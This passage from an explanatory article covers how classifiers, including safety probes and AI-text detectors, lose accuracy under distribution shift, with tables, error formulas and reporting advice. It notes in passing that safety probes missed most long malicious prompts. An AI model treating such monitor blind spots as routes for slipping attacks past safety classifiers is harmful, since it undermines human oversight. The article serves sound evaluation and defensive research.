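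The first probe missed almost nine in ten long attacks, but its overall error was slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, a language model given the same job. Measuring how far long prompts are from short ones would not have revealed the problem either, because harmless and malicious prompts both became longer and the probe made no mistakes on the harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues found no method that was best on every kind of shift.

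The direction of transfer between two corpora also matters. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained detectors on four benchmarks and tested each on all four. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught when its threshold was set to falsely flag 1% of human texts.

| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (mixed) | FAID (academic) | MIRAGE (mixed) |
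|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE caught 89% of the machine-written peer reviews, while the one trained on peer reviews caught 26% of the machine text in MIRAGE. A symmetric distance between the two corpora would be the same in both directions, so it can't explain this gap by itself. MIRAGE is the harder benchmark, but a detector trained on it caught 78% of its machine text, so difficulty explains only part of the gap. The detectors also differed in size and amount of training text, which may have contributed.

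Shen and colleagues expected detectors to have more trouble with another benchmark than with a new topic within MAGE, because the text-generating models change as well. For new topics, the detection rate averaged 59%. But when they tested the MAGE detector on HC3, an early collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, the rate averaged 90%, better than on MAGE. HC3 may be easy, but they trained no detector on it, so there is no in-domain score to compare with.

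### Testing on the target itself

Defenders of named-domain tests can reply that such tests are direct evidence about the domains they name. Someone who plans to use a classifier only on tweets should test it on tweets, and does not need to know how far tweets are from film reviews. For a new domain, a small labelled sample will often be more useful than any distance. With n labelled texts and an accuracy of p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

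1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If accuracy is 80%, labelling 100 texts gives an estimate with a margin of error of eight points, which is enough to catch the failures that matter most. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes flagged at most 43% of the new malicious prompts, so labelling 20 of them would have exposed the problem.

A distance that has predicted accuracy well on similar shifts can still be worth using when the expected drop is small. Chang and colleagues predicted accuracy on new product categories from vocabulary drift, with a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. At an accuracy of 85%, estimating it that precisely from a labelled sample would take about 2,000 texts.

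Labels from the target can also improve the model. On one set of essays from a domain absent from the training data, Shen and colleagues raised a detector's accuracy from 73% to 92% by training it further on labelled essays. The gain was smaller with only ten labelled examples of each class. Adaptation raised the average detection rate on new MAGE topics from 59% to 63%, and combining the adapted and original detectors raised it to 69%.

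### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy on unlabelled target text from the model's behaviour. The simplest one takes the average of the model's confidence on that text. If the model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and likewise at every other confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy.

Under a shift, a detector's average confidence can be far higher than its accuracy. Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 texts from the MAGE topics they had held out. Their detector was at least 95% confident about 99.4% of them, but was right about only 69% of that group. Average confidence would therefore have put its accuracy at about 95% or higher, which is at least 25 points too high. The detector labelled 60% of the human texts as machine-written with near certainty.

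A more careful method uses labelled source texts to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of those texts below it equals the model's error rate on them. The share of target texts below the same threshold is the estimated target error. This corrects for general overconfidence, but it still assumes that the share of target texts below the threshold is close to the model's actual error rate on them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that many older models were often more confident about unfamiliar text than about their own test data. Pretrained models did better, but their confidence still did not cleanly separate the two kinds of text.

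Another approach runs two models on the target and uses their rate of agreement as the estimate. For a task with two labels,

agreement − average accuracy = share both get wrong − ½ · share on which they disagree

If two models are both right on 60 texts, both wrong on 30 and disagree on 10, they agree on 90% but their average accuracy is 65%. Agreement is a poor estimate of accuracy when models share mistakes, as models with similar training often do. Clymer and colleagues compared a tuned reward model with an untuned version that preferred the more predictable answer. The two agreed on 70% of target examples, and the tuned model's accuracy was 66%, so on average the estimate was close. But the tuned model was much more likely to be wrong where the untuned one was wrong, and this overlap grew with model size.

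One can also train a separate model to predict errors. *CorrectGuard* (2026) does this for safety classifiers, using labelled datasets to learn when a classifier is wrong and then testing on a dataset held out of training. The baseline assumes that the classifier is always right. The most consistent method, which gives a language model labelled examples in its prompt, improved on this baseline by 10 to 26 percentage points. Two of the three methods beat the baseline on 11 of 13 unseen datasets. The improvement was generally smaller for more accurate classifiers.

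Accuracy on the source corpus does not reliably predict accuracy on the target. Yuan and colleagues compared source and target scores across models that varied in size and training. In sentiment analysis, the two rose together linearly. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, target accuracy mostly fell at first as source accuracy rose, and increased only later. On one set of altered toxic comments, target accuracy fell throughout as source accuracy rose. Finding out which pattern applies requires labelled target data.

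### What to report about a shift

A reader can judge a claim of robustness if the report gives the size of the shift between domains on a known scale and separates the performance lost to the shift from the performance lost because the target domain is harder. The table gives an example for a sentiment classifier, with invented numbers.

| | Film reviews to tweets | Tweets to film reviews |
|---|---|---|
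| Chi-square per word: 500 most common words, 200,000 words per corpus | 14 | 14 |
| Self-distance of source and target, chi-square | 4 and 6 | 6 and 4 |
| Energy distance: named encoder, 5,000 texts per corpus | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Self-distance of source and target, energy distance | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unseen source texts | 90% | 78% |
| Accuracy on the target | 75% | 82% |
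| Accuracy of a target-trained model on the target | 78% | 90% |

The chi-square and energy distances are both well above their self-distances, and because the two measures come from different families, they are less likely to share errors. If chi-square were high but the energy distance were close to its self-distance, the corpora might differ mainly in wording, or the encoder might have lost the difference. Naming the encoder and the sample sizes lets other researchers repeat the measurement. Using the same encoder to measure how web text drifts over several years would give readers another reference point.

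The last three rows show a source drop of 15 points and a target drop of 3 points for the first classifier, and a source drop of −4 points and a target drop of 8 points for the second. Averaging accuracy over the two directions would hide these differences.

Researchers who test a safety classifier should report missed attacks and false alarms separately for each kind of shift, such as longer prompts or new phrasing. They should also list every dataset they tried and state whether they chose the final ones before seeing the scores.
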